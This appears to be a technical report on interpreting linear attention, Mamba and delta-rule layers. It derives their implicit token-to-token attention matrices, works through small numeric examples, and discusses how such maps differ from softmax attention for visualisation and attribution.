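# Interpreting Linear and Efficient Attention: Maps, Attribution and Causal Tests Without a Softmax Matrix

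## What takes the place of the attention matrix

A language model represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, only attention layers move information between tokens. For every pair of tokens, attention computes a weight that determines how much of token $j$ goes into the output at token $i$. These weights form a matrix. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained models compute, have relied on this matrix since transformers appeared. They plot it, trace predictions back through it, and block single entries to see whether the prediction changes.

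The matrix also takes a lot of computation, because its size grows with the square of the text's length. Designers have looked for more efficient ways to mix tokens, and the most successful (linear attention, state-space models, gated recurrences) store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and never compute the pairwise weights. Several widely used models now use such layers for most of their token mixing. How many of the existing interpretability tools still work on these layers depends on which features of the matrix are missing, which can mostly be read from the layers' formulas.

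### Softmax attention and its four properties

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around what is now the standard mechanism, softmax attention. At each position $i$ the layer applies three learned linear maps to the incoming vector and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output is a weighted sum of values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

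Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which keeps a text-generating model from using tokens it has not yet produced. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and each has its own matrix $A$.

Interpretability tools rely on four properties of the attention matrix $A$. First, the model computes it explicitly on the way to the output, so one can read it by saving an intermediate result. (Fast GPU code computes the matrix in blocks and discards them, but the plain formula gives the same numbers.) Second, it depends on the input. One head produces different matrices for different texts, so a map can describe a particular prediction rather than the model in general. Third, its entries are non-negative because exponentials are positive, so a reader can treat each weight as an amount. Fourth, each row sums to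 one, so a reader can also treat the weights as shares. Shares fit on one colour scale, and the product of the matrices from successive layers also has rows that sum to one.

Because its weights must sum to one, softmax attention cannot switch a head off. When no earlier token is relevant, the weights spread out over the tokens instead of vanishing, as *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) recounts. A weight of 0.3 may therefore mean that a token matters, or may only reflect this constraint.

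### Regrouping the sum into a state

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from the observation that the exponential is just one choice of similarity between a query and a key. Any non-negative function would do in its place. They chose one that splits into a product, $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where the feature map $\phi$ transforms queries and keys separately. The weight becomes

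$$A_{ij} = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_l)}$$

and because the query no longer sits inside an exponential with the key, it moves outside the sum over tokens:

$$o_i = \frac{S_i\, \phi(q_i)}{z_i^\top \phi(q_i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)$$

This is linear attention, and the matrix $S_i$ is the recurrent state. To advance by one token, the layer adds one outer product, $v_t \phi(k_t)^\top$, to the state and one vector to $z$. This addition is the token's write, after which the layer can discard the token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the causal half of a softmax matrix holds about five billion weights per head, whereas a state with 128 key and 128 value dimensions holds 16,384 numbers for a text of any length.

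Softmax attention can't be regrouped this way with a finite state. Mongaras and Larson show why by expanding the exponential into its Taylor series, $\sum_n (q^\top k)^n / n!$. Each term has a recurrent form, but the state for the $n$-th term has $d_k^n$ rows. With 128 dimensions, the second term alone needs about two million numbers, and the series has infinitely many terms. Linear attention with no feature map keeps only the $n = 1$ term.

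The 2020 design by Katharopoulos and colleagues keeps nearly everything needed for an attention map. It uses $\phi(x) = \mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$, which equals $x + 1$ for positive inputs and $e^x$ for negative ones, so it is always positive. The implied weights depend on the input and are never negative, and the denominator makes each row sum to one. The design doesn't compute these weights explicitly, but a few lines of code can.

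Later designs did not stay there. The version that most current work builds on drops both the feature map and the denominator, as Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) set it out in *Gated Delta Networks*:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Token $j$ now enters the output at $t$ with weight $k_j^\top q_t$, a raw dot product. This weight can be negative, and the weights in a row need not sum to one. An experiment by Mongaras and Larson suggests that models lose little when the row sum is not fixed. They trained language models of about 300 million parameters on three text collections and replaced the softmax denominator with a simple vector norm of the output. The loss curves closely followed those of ordinary softmax attention. A learned gate in the same place did slightly worse and made training less stable. At least in models of that size, some control over the scale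 of the output seems to be what matters, and having rows sum to one seems mainly to make the map easier to read.

### Forgetting and overwriting

The plain recurrence adds associations but never removes them. A 128-dimensional key space can hold at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys, so once the recurrence has to store more associations than that, the writes overlap and a query returns a blend of stored values. Yang and colleagues describe two remedies and combine them.

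One remedy is the forget gate, a factor $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token and applies to the whole state before writing: $S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$. Old writes shrink at every step, at a rate that depends on the token. The other remedy is the delta rule. The layer looks up what the state returns for the current key, removes it, and writes the new value. A write strength $\beta_t$ sets how completely the new value replaces the old one.

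For example, suppose two tokens write under the same unit-length key, first the value 5 and then the value 7. A matching query retrieves 12 from the plain state. With a forget gate of 0.5 at the second step, it retrieves 9.5. With the delta rule at full strength, it retrieves 7 because the second value completely replaces the first.

Together the two remedies give the gated delta rule:

$$S_t = g_t\, S_{t-1} E_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad E_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

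Here $E_t$ is the erasing factor, which removes what the state holds under the current key. With $g_t = 1$, the update is the pure delta rule, and the layer is known as DeltaNet. Removing the erasing factor as well leaves plain linear attention, up to the write strength. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG2-GDN*, derive the delta rule differently, as learning that happens while the model runs. The goal is a state that satisfies $S k_t \approx v_t$. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\beta_t$ is exactly the DeltaNet update. Plain linear attention instead takes its step on $-\langle S k_t, v_t \rangle$, which has no lower bound, so the state can keep growing.

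The same formula also has the form

$$S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - g_t S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

and here something new for interpretability comes into view. What a token writes is the gap between its value and what the state already returned for its key. A token that repeats known information writes next to nothing, however relevant it looks. There is also a choice of bookkeeping. One can charge the erased content to the new token, as part of its write, or one can subtract it from the earlier tokens that put it there. Both descriptions are exact, and they give different maps.

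Under the second description, weights can be negative even when all keys and queries are non-negative. Suppose $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with full write strength, no forgetting, and a query $q = (0, 1)$ at the second step. The first key is orthogonal to the query, so plain linear attention would give token 1 a weight of zero. But the second token erased the part of the first token's write that lay along $k_2$, and the query overlaps with $k_2$. Token 1 therefore gets a weight of $-0.48$ and token 2 gets $0.8$, so the row sums to $0.32$.

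The choice of update determines which tokens can still influence the output. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1.3-billion-parameter models with a retrieval task that hides one key-value pair in a long stretch of filler. With 8,000 tokens and repetitive filler, DeltaNet recovered the value 98.8% of the time, Mamba-2 (which has a forget gate but no delta rule) 30.4%, and a model with both 91.8%. With 4,000 tokens and real essays as filler, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2%, and the combined model 92.2%. Repetitive filler takes up little of the memory, so forgetting only hurts retrieval. Essays fill the memory, so a layer that cannot clear its state does worse. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) accordingly class DeltaNet's selectivity as weak in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*. The erasing factor clears at most one direction of the state per token, so the layer cannot quickly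 clear its whole state.

A token-to-token map is possible for all these rules because their gates depend on the current token and never on the state. For a given text, each step therefore changes the old state only by multiplication and addition. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, call such recurrences affine, and count Mamba and Gated DeltaNet among them. An affine recurrence unrolls into a sum with one term per earlier token, and the coefficients of that sum form the implicit attention matrix. An older recurrent network that passes its state through a tanh at each step has no such sum. The implicit matrix still differs in kind from the softmax one. Every gate and erasure between $j$ and $i$ acts on what token $j$ wrote, so $A_{ij}$ depends on all the tokens in between, while in softmax attention the other tokens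 affect $A_{ij}$ only through the denominator.

### The main members of the family

Four names recur in the literature, and each is a variant of the update above.

- Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, gives every cell of its state a forget factor of its own, so its implicit weights differ from one channel to the next; Mamba-2 simplified this to one factor per head.
- RWKV began with fixed decay rates for each channel. Its seventh version uses $S_t = S_{t-1}(\mathrm{diag}(d_t) - a_t b_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$, a looser delta rule in which the erased direction need not be the current key.
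- Gated DeltaNet is the gated delta rule as written, with one $g_t$ and one $\beta_t$ per head.
- Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the single forget factor with one per key dimension: $S_t = S_{t-1} D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix. If all its entries are equal, *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes, the rule falls back to Gated DeltaNet.

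These designs are still changing. In KDA, $\beta_t$ controls both how much the layer erases and how much it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses a separate gate for each, with its own value for every channel. Anyone who wants to read $\beta_t$ as "how much this token matters" should first check which version they are working with.

Notation also differs between papers. Many write $\alpha_t$ for the forget gate, and some, including Sun and colleagues and Hatamizadeh and colleagues, transpose the state, so the output is $S_t^\top q_t$ and the erasing factor is on the left. Combining code that follows one convention with formulas that follow the other will produce a map that looks plausible but is wrong.

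The recurrence is only part of the layer. In Gated DeltaNet, queries, keys and values each pass through a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a nonlinearity, so the vector $v_j$ already contains a little information from the tokens just before $j$. The layer then rescales queries and keys to unit length. After the recurrence, it normalises what it reads from the state and applies an output gate.

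### Which models contain these layers

Most large models that use linear layers are hybrids that keep some softmax attention, because a fixed-size state cannot match its recall over long texts. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) documents the layouts of several. Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax layer. Kimi Linear, from Moonshot AI, has 20 KDA layers and seven layers that use a memory-saving form of softmax attention. Zamba2 consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers, with added attention modules that share their parameters. *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, a survey by Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), also covers MiniMax-01, which uses softmax attention in one layer out of eight, and Jamba, which alternates attention with Mamba.

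Outside researchers can inspect some of these models. Zhang and the Kimi Team (2025) released the KDA code and trained models with *Kimi Linear*. Researchers can also convert a trained transformer. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes converting 21 of the 28 layers in a small Qwen3 model to KDA, while every fourth layer kept its original attention. The forget gates in that model started with a median half-life of about 6.3 tokens, so a typical key dimension loses about a tenth of its content at each step unless training changes the gate.

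Several of these designs use three linear-attention layers for every softmax-attention layer. In Qwen3.5, for example, a tool that collects only softmax matrices captures a quarter of the token mixing.

### Mixing without comparing tokens

Some designs drop the comparison of queries with keys, or the comparison of each token with every other token. This report calls them learned global mixing, because the layer combines tokens through patterns or slots that training fixes once for all inputs. The Attention Free Transformer replaces the dot product with learned biases for pairs of positions, and Hyena uses long convolutions with multiplicative gates around them. Linformer keeps the softmax but first compresses the sequence into a small number of slots, so its matrix relates tokens to slots. Fichtl and colleagues, who survey several of these designs, judge the early variants no longer competitive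 for language. They are still instructive because they have the opposite limitation to a recurrent layer. Their mixing pattern can be read directly from the parameters, but it reveals little about any one text.

### Three aims that are easy to run together

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A researcher might plot one head and find a large weight from the last position to "keys". This is visualisation, which describes how a layer mixes tokens. The plotted numbers only have to be the ones the layer uses.

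Attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed, through every layer and route, to the prediction of "are" rather than some other word. Even a perfect plot of one head cannot provide these scores, because by the middle of a network the vector at the position of "keys" also holds information from other tokens, and later layers may not use what the head passed on.

Either kind of explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Researchers usually test this by intervention. If "keys" drives the prediction according to the explanation, then removing "keys", or blocking the path from it, should change the prediction more than removing a token with a low score. Vaswani and colleagues relied on plots rather than such a test when they remarked that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and that many heads appeared to follow sentence structure.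 Researchers disputed whether softmax weights explain predictions long before linear layers became common, so the softmax matrix is a baseline with known faults.

Maps, attribution and causal tests rely on different properties. A colour plot needs non-negative entries and comparable rows, or else a colour scale that covers both positive and negative values. Attribution methods that multiply matrices across layers need the entries in each row to act as shares of a total. For causal tests, an explicit softmax matrix lets the experimenter intervene on each pair of tokens separately, while in a recurrent layer the experimenter has to change a write, a gate or the state itself.

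The table compares the mechanisms on the four properties. "No guarantee" means that the formula permits violations; how often they occur in a trained model has to be measured.

| Mechanism | Computed explicitly | Depends on the input | Non-negative | Rows sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear attention with positive feature map and denominator | No, but recoverable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
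| Linear attention without them | No, but recoverable | Yes | No guarantee | No |
| Forget gate only (Mamba, Mamba-2) | No, but recoverable; one matrix per channel in Mamba | Yes, including the tokens in between | No guarantee | No |
| Delta rule (DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, KDA, RWKV-7) | No, but recoverable | Yes, including the tokens in between | No, erasure produces negative weights | No |
| Learned position patterns (the fixed part of Hyena) | Yes, from the parameters | No, apart from the gates around them | No guarantee | No guarantee |
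| Learned slots (Linformer) | Yes, from tokens to slots | Yes | Yes | Yes, over slots |

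## Computing the token-to-token weights of a linear layer

The implicit attention matrix $A$ can be computed from the queries, keys, gates and write strengths that a linear layer already produces. Substituting the recurrence into itself until no earlier state is left, then multiplying by the query at position $i$, gives a weighted sum of the values $v_j$, in which the coefficient of each $v_j$ is $A_{ij}$. The algebra is short, but it is easy to forget when reading the result that $A$ is not a softmax matrix.

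### Unrolling the recurrence

Mamba needs notation of its own, but most of the other updates introduced so far fit the form

$$S_t = S_{t-1} M_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

where the matrix $M_t$ stands for everything the layer does to the old state at step $t$. A layer without a write strength has $\beta_t = 1$. Starting from an empty state, the first two steps give

$$S_1 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top, \qquad S_2 = \beta_1 v_1 k_1^\top M_2 + \beta_2 v_2 k_2^\top$$

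Every later step multiplies all the older terms by one more matrix on the right. After $i$ steps the state is therefore a sum with one term per token, and multiplying it by $q_i$ turns everything behind $v_j$ into a single number:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top M_{j+1} M_{j+2} \cdots M_i\, q_i$$

The diagonal weight is $\beta_i k_i^\top q_i$, with no $M$ factors. If a model resumes from a stored state $S_0$, its output has one extra term, $S_0 M_1 \cdots M_i q_i$, which does not come from any token in the current text.

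What remains is to insert the $M_t$ of each design.

| Layer | $M_t$ | $A_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $I$ | $k_j^\top q_i$ |
| Constant decay $\gamma$ | $\gamma I$ | $\gamma^{\,i-j}\, k_j^\top q_i$ |
| One forget gate per head | $g_t I$ | $\left(\prod_{l=j+1}^{i} g_l\right) k_j^\top q_i$ |
| One forget gate per key dimension | $\mathrm{diag}(g_t)$ | $\sum_m k_j[m]\, q_i[m] \prod_{l=j+1}^{i} g_l[m]$ |
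| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ | $\beta_j k_j^\top (I - \beta_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}^\top) \cdots (I - \beta_i k_i k_i^\top)\, q_i$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $g_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | the DeltaNet weight times $\prod_{l=j+1}^{i} g_l$ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $D_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | the general formula; the gates no longer factor out |

For plain linear attention, the matrix is $QK^\top$ with zeros above the diagonal. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the parallel form of the layer. A constant decay factor shrinks each weight by an amount that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The DeltaNet row comes from the unrolled sum that *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives as a step toward a fast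 training algorithm.

There is no need to multiply these matrices out. One can carry the query backwards through the text instead. Set $r = q_i$ and go through the tokens from $l = i$ down to $l = 1$. At each token, record the weight $A_{il} = \beta_l k_l^\top r$, then replace $r$ by $M_l r$, which for the gated delta rule is

$$r \leftarrow g_l \left( r - \beta_l (k_l^\top r)\, k_l \right)$$

Each step takes two vector operations, and the procedure is also a reasonable description of what the layer does. At each token, the query loses some or all of its component along that token's key, and what remains is used to compute the weights on older tokens.

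The product of the gates over a few thousand tokens becomes too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so an implementation that divides one cumulative product by another will end up dividing zero by zero. Adding up the logarithms of the gates and exponentiating the difference between two cumulative sums avoids this.

The newest designs, which separate erasing from writing, need one more generalisation. *ReWY* (2026), a paper on faster training, covers four delta-rule layers with one recurrence that has a decay vector, an erase gate $b_t$ and a write gate $w_t$. In the notation used here, its transition matrix is $M_t = D_t (I - (b_t \odot k_t)\, k_t^\top)$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and each token writes $w_t \odot v_t$ instead of $\beta_t v_t$. Setting every component of both gates to $\beta_t$ recovers DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet, depending on the decay. In the Gated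 DeltaNet-2 of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, however, the components of $w_t$ differ, so the coefficient of $v_j$ is a number times the vector $w_j$. This gives one map per value channel, and the maps differ only in the scale of each column.

### Mamba's matrices

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, carried out the same derivation for Mamba. A Mamba layer treats each channel of its input separately. For one channel with inputs $x_t$, which are plain numbers, the state $h_t$ is a vector of $N$ numbers, and

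$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $\bar A_t$ is the transition matrix, which is diagonal, and should not be confused with the weights $A_{ij}$. Unrolling from an empty state gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{l=j+1}^{i} \bar A_l \right) \bar B_j$$

So $C_i$ corresponds to the query, $\bar B_j$ to the key and $x_j$ to the value. The layer computes $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$ from a step size $\Delta_t$, a positive number that depends on the token, and with this inserted the weight becomes

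$$A_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m]\, B_j[m]\; \Delta_j \exp\!\left( a[m] \sum_{l=j+1}^{i} \Delta_l \right)$$

where the $a[m]$ are learned negative numbers. A large $\Delta$ thus does two things at once: it strengthens what the token writes and shrinks what the earlier tokens wrote. Ali and colleagues simplify the expression by replacing the smooth function that keeps $\Delta$ positive with one that sets negative inputs to exactly zero. In this approximation some tokens have $\Delta = 0$, and the layer skips them entirely, with no write and no forgetting.

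The tokens between two positions can determine whether the earlier token has any weight at the later position, as in a counting task from the same paper. At each position in a string of bits, the model has to output the number of consecutive ones ending there. For 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. A recurrent channel solves this if its forget gate equals the current bit. The weight of the second token at the fifth position is then the product of the gates at positions three, four and five, which is zero. If the third bit is changed to a one, the weight becomes one, although the second and fifth tokens are the same as before. Ali and colleagues prove that a single softmax head can't do this task for more than two tokens, but their proof covers only heads whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, which are much simpler than the heads of real models.

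In their 2023 paper on gated linear attention, Yang and colleagues write a layer with a separate gate for every cell of the state as $S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ (up to transposition). If the gates differ only between key dimensions, every value channel receives the same token-to-token weights, so one matrix describes the head. If they also differ between value channels, as in Mamba, each channel needs its own matrix. Ali and colleagues count 384 channels per layer in a tiny vision version of Mamba, compared with three heads in a transformer of the same class. All 384 matrices share the same $B$ and $C$ and differ only through $\Delta$ and $a$, so they have a common pattern that fades at different rates.

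### Three tokens, five mechanisms

A small example shows how far the resulting weights can differ for the same keys and the same query. Take

$$k_1 = (1, 0), \quad k_2 = (0, 1), \quad k_3 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad q_3 = (0, 1)$$

The query at the third token equals the second key, and its dot products with the three keys are 0, 1 and 0.8. All write strengths are 1, and any forget gate is 0.5 at every step.

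| Mechanism | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, without the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Linear attention, no denominator | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Linear attention with forget gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Delta rule | −0.48 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Delta rule with forget gate | −0.12 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

Softmax gives the first token 17% of the total weight even though its key is orthogonal to the query, because the exponential of zero is one. In linear attention, the weights are the dot products themselves. The forget gate halves the weight of token 2, so token 3 has the largest weight even though token 2 still matches the query best.

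The delta rule changes the picture more. Carrying the query backwards, the first weight is $k_3^\top q_3 = 0.8$. The query then loses its component along $k_3$:

$$(0, 1) - 0.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.48,\ 0.36)$$

The remaining vector has an overlap of 0.36 with $k_2$, which is the weight of token 2. Removing its component along $k_2$ leaves $(-0.48, 0)$. The overlap of this vector with $k_1$ is $-0.48$, which is the weight of token 1.

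As with two tokens, the negative weight of token 1 comes from overlapping keys. Token 3 clears the state along $k_3$, which overlaps with $k_1$ by 0.6, so the direction $(1, 0)$ of token 1's write becomes

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64,\ -0.48)$$

The query reads the second dimension, where token 1 now has a negative component. If $k_3$ had been orthogonal to $k_1$, the weight would have been zero. A negative weight of this kind is a side effect of overwriting and does not show that token 1 counts as evidence against something.

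To check the whole row of weights against the recurrence, let the values be 5, 7 and 1. After two tokens the state is $(5, 7)$. Reading it with the key $k_3$ gives $5 \times 0.6 + 7 \times 0.8 = 8.6$. The new value is 1, so the layer writes the difference, $-7.6$, along $k_3$, and the state becomes $(0.44, 0.92)$. Reading this state with the query gives 0.92. The weights give the same result, $-0.48 \times 5 + 0.36 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.92$.

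The row no longer sums to one because the delta rule has no denominator. Its sum is the output the layer would give if every value were 1. For the query $(0, 1)$, the sum is 0.68. For a query equal to $k_3$, the weights would be 0, 0 and 1, because at full write strength the state returns exactly the latest value under the latest key. Between these cases, the sum can rise or fall with the direction of the query. Dividing the weights by the sum to get "shares" would introduce numbers the layer never uses, and the sum could be close to zero.

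The same output has a second exact description, which Yang and colleagues use in the DeltaNet paper. They write the state as a plain sum $\sum_j u_j k_j^\top$, in which each token's value gives way to a "pseudo" value $u_j$, the correction that the token actually wrote. In the example the pseudo-values are 5, 7 and $-7.6$, and the weights go back to 0, 1 and 0.8. This is the charging of erased content to the new token that the comparison of update rules already brought up. The two maps have an exact relation. If $P$ is $QK^\top$ with zeros above the diagonal, $L$ is $KK^\top$ with zeros on and above the diagonal, and $B$ is the diagonal matrix of write strengths, then for DeltaNet

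$$A = P\,(I + B L)^{-1} B$$

For a token-to-token map, $A$ is usually the better choice, because $v_j$ comes from token $j$, while $u_j$ also contains what the state returned for that token's key. It's easy to use $P$ by accident, because efficient implementations contain a "score matrix". In Gated DeltaNet-2, for example, Hatamizadeh and colleagues define this matrix from decayed queries and keys alone, which makes it the counterpart of $P$. It therefore applies to the corrections $u_j$, not the values $v_j$.

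### Checks and costs

As a check, multiplying the matrix by the values should reproduce what the layer reads from its state, before normalisation and the output gate. The queries, keys and values must be the ones that enter the recurrence, after the short convolution and any rescaling. If the product differs from the layer's readout by a constant factor, the usual cause is a missing query scale. The ReWY derivation, for instance, absorbs a fixed scale into $Q$ at the start. Mamba's released code also adds a multiple of the current input to each output, and that term belongs on the matrix's diagonal.

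Errors in the order of the factors are harder to notice. The erasing matrices of different tokens do not commute, and the most recent one must be next to the query. Reversing the order gives token 1 in the example a weight of 0 instead of $-0.48$, which looks plausible, perhaps more so than the correct weight. Multiplying the weights by the values reveals the mistake, because the result is 3.32 instead of 0.92.

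Weights can pass this check and still be wrong. A head with 128 value channels outputs 128 numbers per position, but position 4,000 has 4,000 weights, so infinitely many rows of weights reproduce the same output. In the example, the row 0, 0, 0.92 also passes.

A stricter test runs the layer's own code with the original queries, keys and gates but artificial values. This is possible because the weights don't depend on the values once the queries, keys and gates are fixed. If the value of token $j$ is 1 in channel $j$ and 0 in all others, then channel $j$ of the output at position $i$ is $A_{ij}$. The test doesn't require knowing how the kernel (a GPU routine) works internally, and it applies to the delta rule too. A head with 128 value channels gives 128 columns per run, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 32 runs. In Mamba, every channel has its own matrix, so a 1 at position $j$ in all channels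 gives column $j$ of every matrix, and the test takes one run per token. The step sizes and the vectors $B$ and $C$ must keep their original values, because Mamba normally computes them from the same input that serves as the value. For Gated DeltaNet-2, the recovered weights include the write gate of the channel that carried the 1.

Computing these matrices explicitly brings back the quadratic growth in compute and memory that linear layers are designed to avoid. At 4,096 tokens, one matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 megabytes in single precision. Sixteen heads need about a gigabyte per layer, which is manageable, but a Mamba layer with a thousand channels would need 67 gigabytes. Ali and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest that later work look for ways to avoid computing the matrices explicitly.

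Often a single row is enough, such as the last token's row when studying next-word prediction. For Mamba, Ali and colleagues calculate that computing one row takes a number of operations proportional to $D L^2 N$ per layer if the product of transition matrices is recomputed for every entry, where $D$ is the number of channels, $L$ the number of tokens and $N$ the number of state dimensions. Working backwards through the tokens and extending the previous product by one factor each time reduces this to $D L N$. Combining the channels layer by layer as well limits the memory needed to about $D L$ numbers. For delta-rule layers, carrying the query backwards gives the same saving.

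### What the matrices look like in trained models

Ali and colleagues also made the earliest comparison of such matrices with those of a transformer, in the first version of their paper (2024). They ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, two language models of similar size trained on the same text collection, on passages from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. They plotted the matrices for the first 64 tokens at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth.

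The two sets of maps look similar. In both models, deeper layers connect more distant tokens. Many maps concentrate their weight near the diagonal, while some have columns with diffuse weight. For images, the maps from a vision Mamba and a vision transformer both have bands at a fixed distance from the diagonal. This distance equals the number of patches in one row of the image, so the bands link each patch with its vertical neighbour.

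This comparison may show little about the language models. The paper plots absolute values for Mamba and stretches each map to the full colour range, so a weight of $-0.4$ looks the same as one of $0.4$ and a faint map looks as strong as an intense one. (The paper notes that some of the diffuse columns have little activity.) The transformer maps went through a softmax. This treatment hides any difference in sign or total weight, which is where the formulas suggest the models would differ. The paper also gives no number for the similarity, and 64 tokens are too few to show what happens over the distances at which a fixed-size state begins to fail. It seems reasonable to conclude little more than that Mamba's matrices have readable structure.

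One finding from the image models does match the formula. On average over a test set, the patches closest to the classification token (an extra token whose final vector is used for the prediction) influenced it most, and this region moved when the token's position changed. A product of forget factors would produce that pattern, since it shrinks with every step in between. Linear attention without such factors tends to spread its weights more widely. *Bridging the Divide* (Han, Pu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in small image transformers and found that softmax attention placed clearly more weight on each patch's immediate neighbourhood than two linear variants did. Masking the 7-by-7 window around every query still reduced one linear variant's accuracy from 70.0% to 20.0%, while masking 49 random tokens left it at 69.5%.

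### What the weights leave out

The weights are exact coefficients of the value vectors only, so a large weight on a value vector of negligible length adds almost nothing to the output. Even the sign of a weight depends on an arbitrary choice. Flipping the signs of both $k_j$ and $v_j$ doesn't change the write $v_j k_j^\top$ or the erasure, which contains $k_j$ twice. The state and every output stay the same, but the whole column of weights for token $j$ changes sign. In plain linear attention, doubling the key and halving the value also preserves the output but doubles the column. Softmax attention doesn't allow these changes, because the key is inside an exponential. A negative weight in a linear layer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a token pushes the output away from anything, and comparing two columns by their weights alone is risky. The token contribution $A_{ij} v_j$ is safer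 to compare because it stays the same under both changes.

A more serious gap is that the map credits a token only with what it adds through its value. In a gated layer, a token also acts through its key and gates, so *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for language models, traces effects through the value, key, retention gate and write gate of Gated DeltaNet. In the three-token example, token 3 has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1, so the map credits it with adding 0.8 to the output. But its erasures also removed 6.88 from the output, which would have been 7 without token 3. The map shows this loss as lower weights for the two older tokens, with token 2 falling from 1 to 0.36 and token 1 from 0 to $-0.48$. A token that closes the forget gate, for instance at the end of a paragraph, could erase all the preceding text and still have a weight near zero in every later row.

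Some information about the query is also missing from the weights, at least in normalised linear attention, which has a denominator. Han and colleagues treat attention as a function from a query to a row of weights and ask whether it is injective, meaning that different queries always give different rows. They prove that softmax attention is injective if the keys span the whole key space and do not all lie in one hyperplane. They also prove that in normalised linear attention, with any continuous feature map that keeps the number of dimensions, some pair of different queries receives identical weights.

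With a feature map that sets negative components to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, tripling a query triples every product $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k_j)$ and also their sum, so the factor cancels in the division. In the example, the queries $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$ both get the weights 0, 0.56 and 0.44. Softmax attention gives $(0, 1)$ the weights 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37, and gives the longer query $(0, 3)$ the more concentrated weights 0.03, 0.63 and 0.34. Linear attention with this kind of feature map therefore can't use a query's length to concentrate its weights. Han and colleagues show that with more strongly nonlinear feature maps, queries pointing in different directions can also get the same weights.

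They then counted how often this happens in DeiT-T, a small image transformer, on the ImageNet validation images. Because floating-point vectors are almost never exactly equal, they counted a case whenever different queries led to rows less than 0.001 apart in Euclidean distance. With softmax attention, nearly every image had no such cases. With linear attention, a large number of images had more than 32. The threshold may favour softmax attention somewhat, because linear attention is more diffuse, and diffuse rows are shorter and so come within 0.001 of each other more easily. A row that spreads its weight evenly over the model's 197 tokens has a length of only 0.07. But they also induced the problem in a softmax model by passing its queries through a function that discards their length, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6%. A function that also merged queries of different directions lowered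 it to 69.9%. The loss of information therefore does reduce accuracy, though modestly in this model, and Mongaras and Larson judge that injectivity and locality together do not fully explain why linear attention performs worse.

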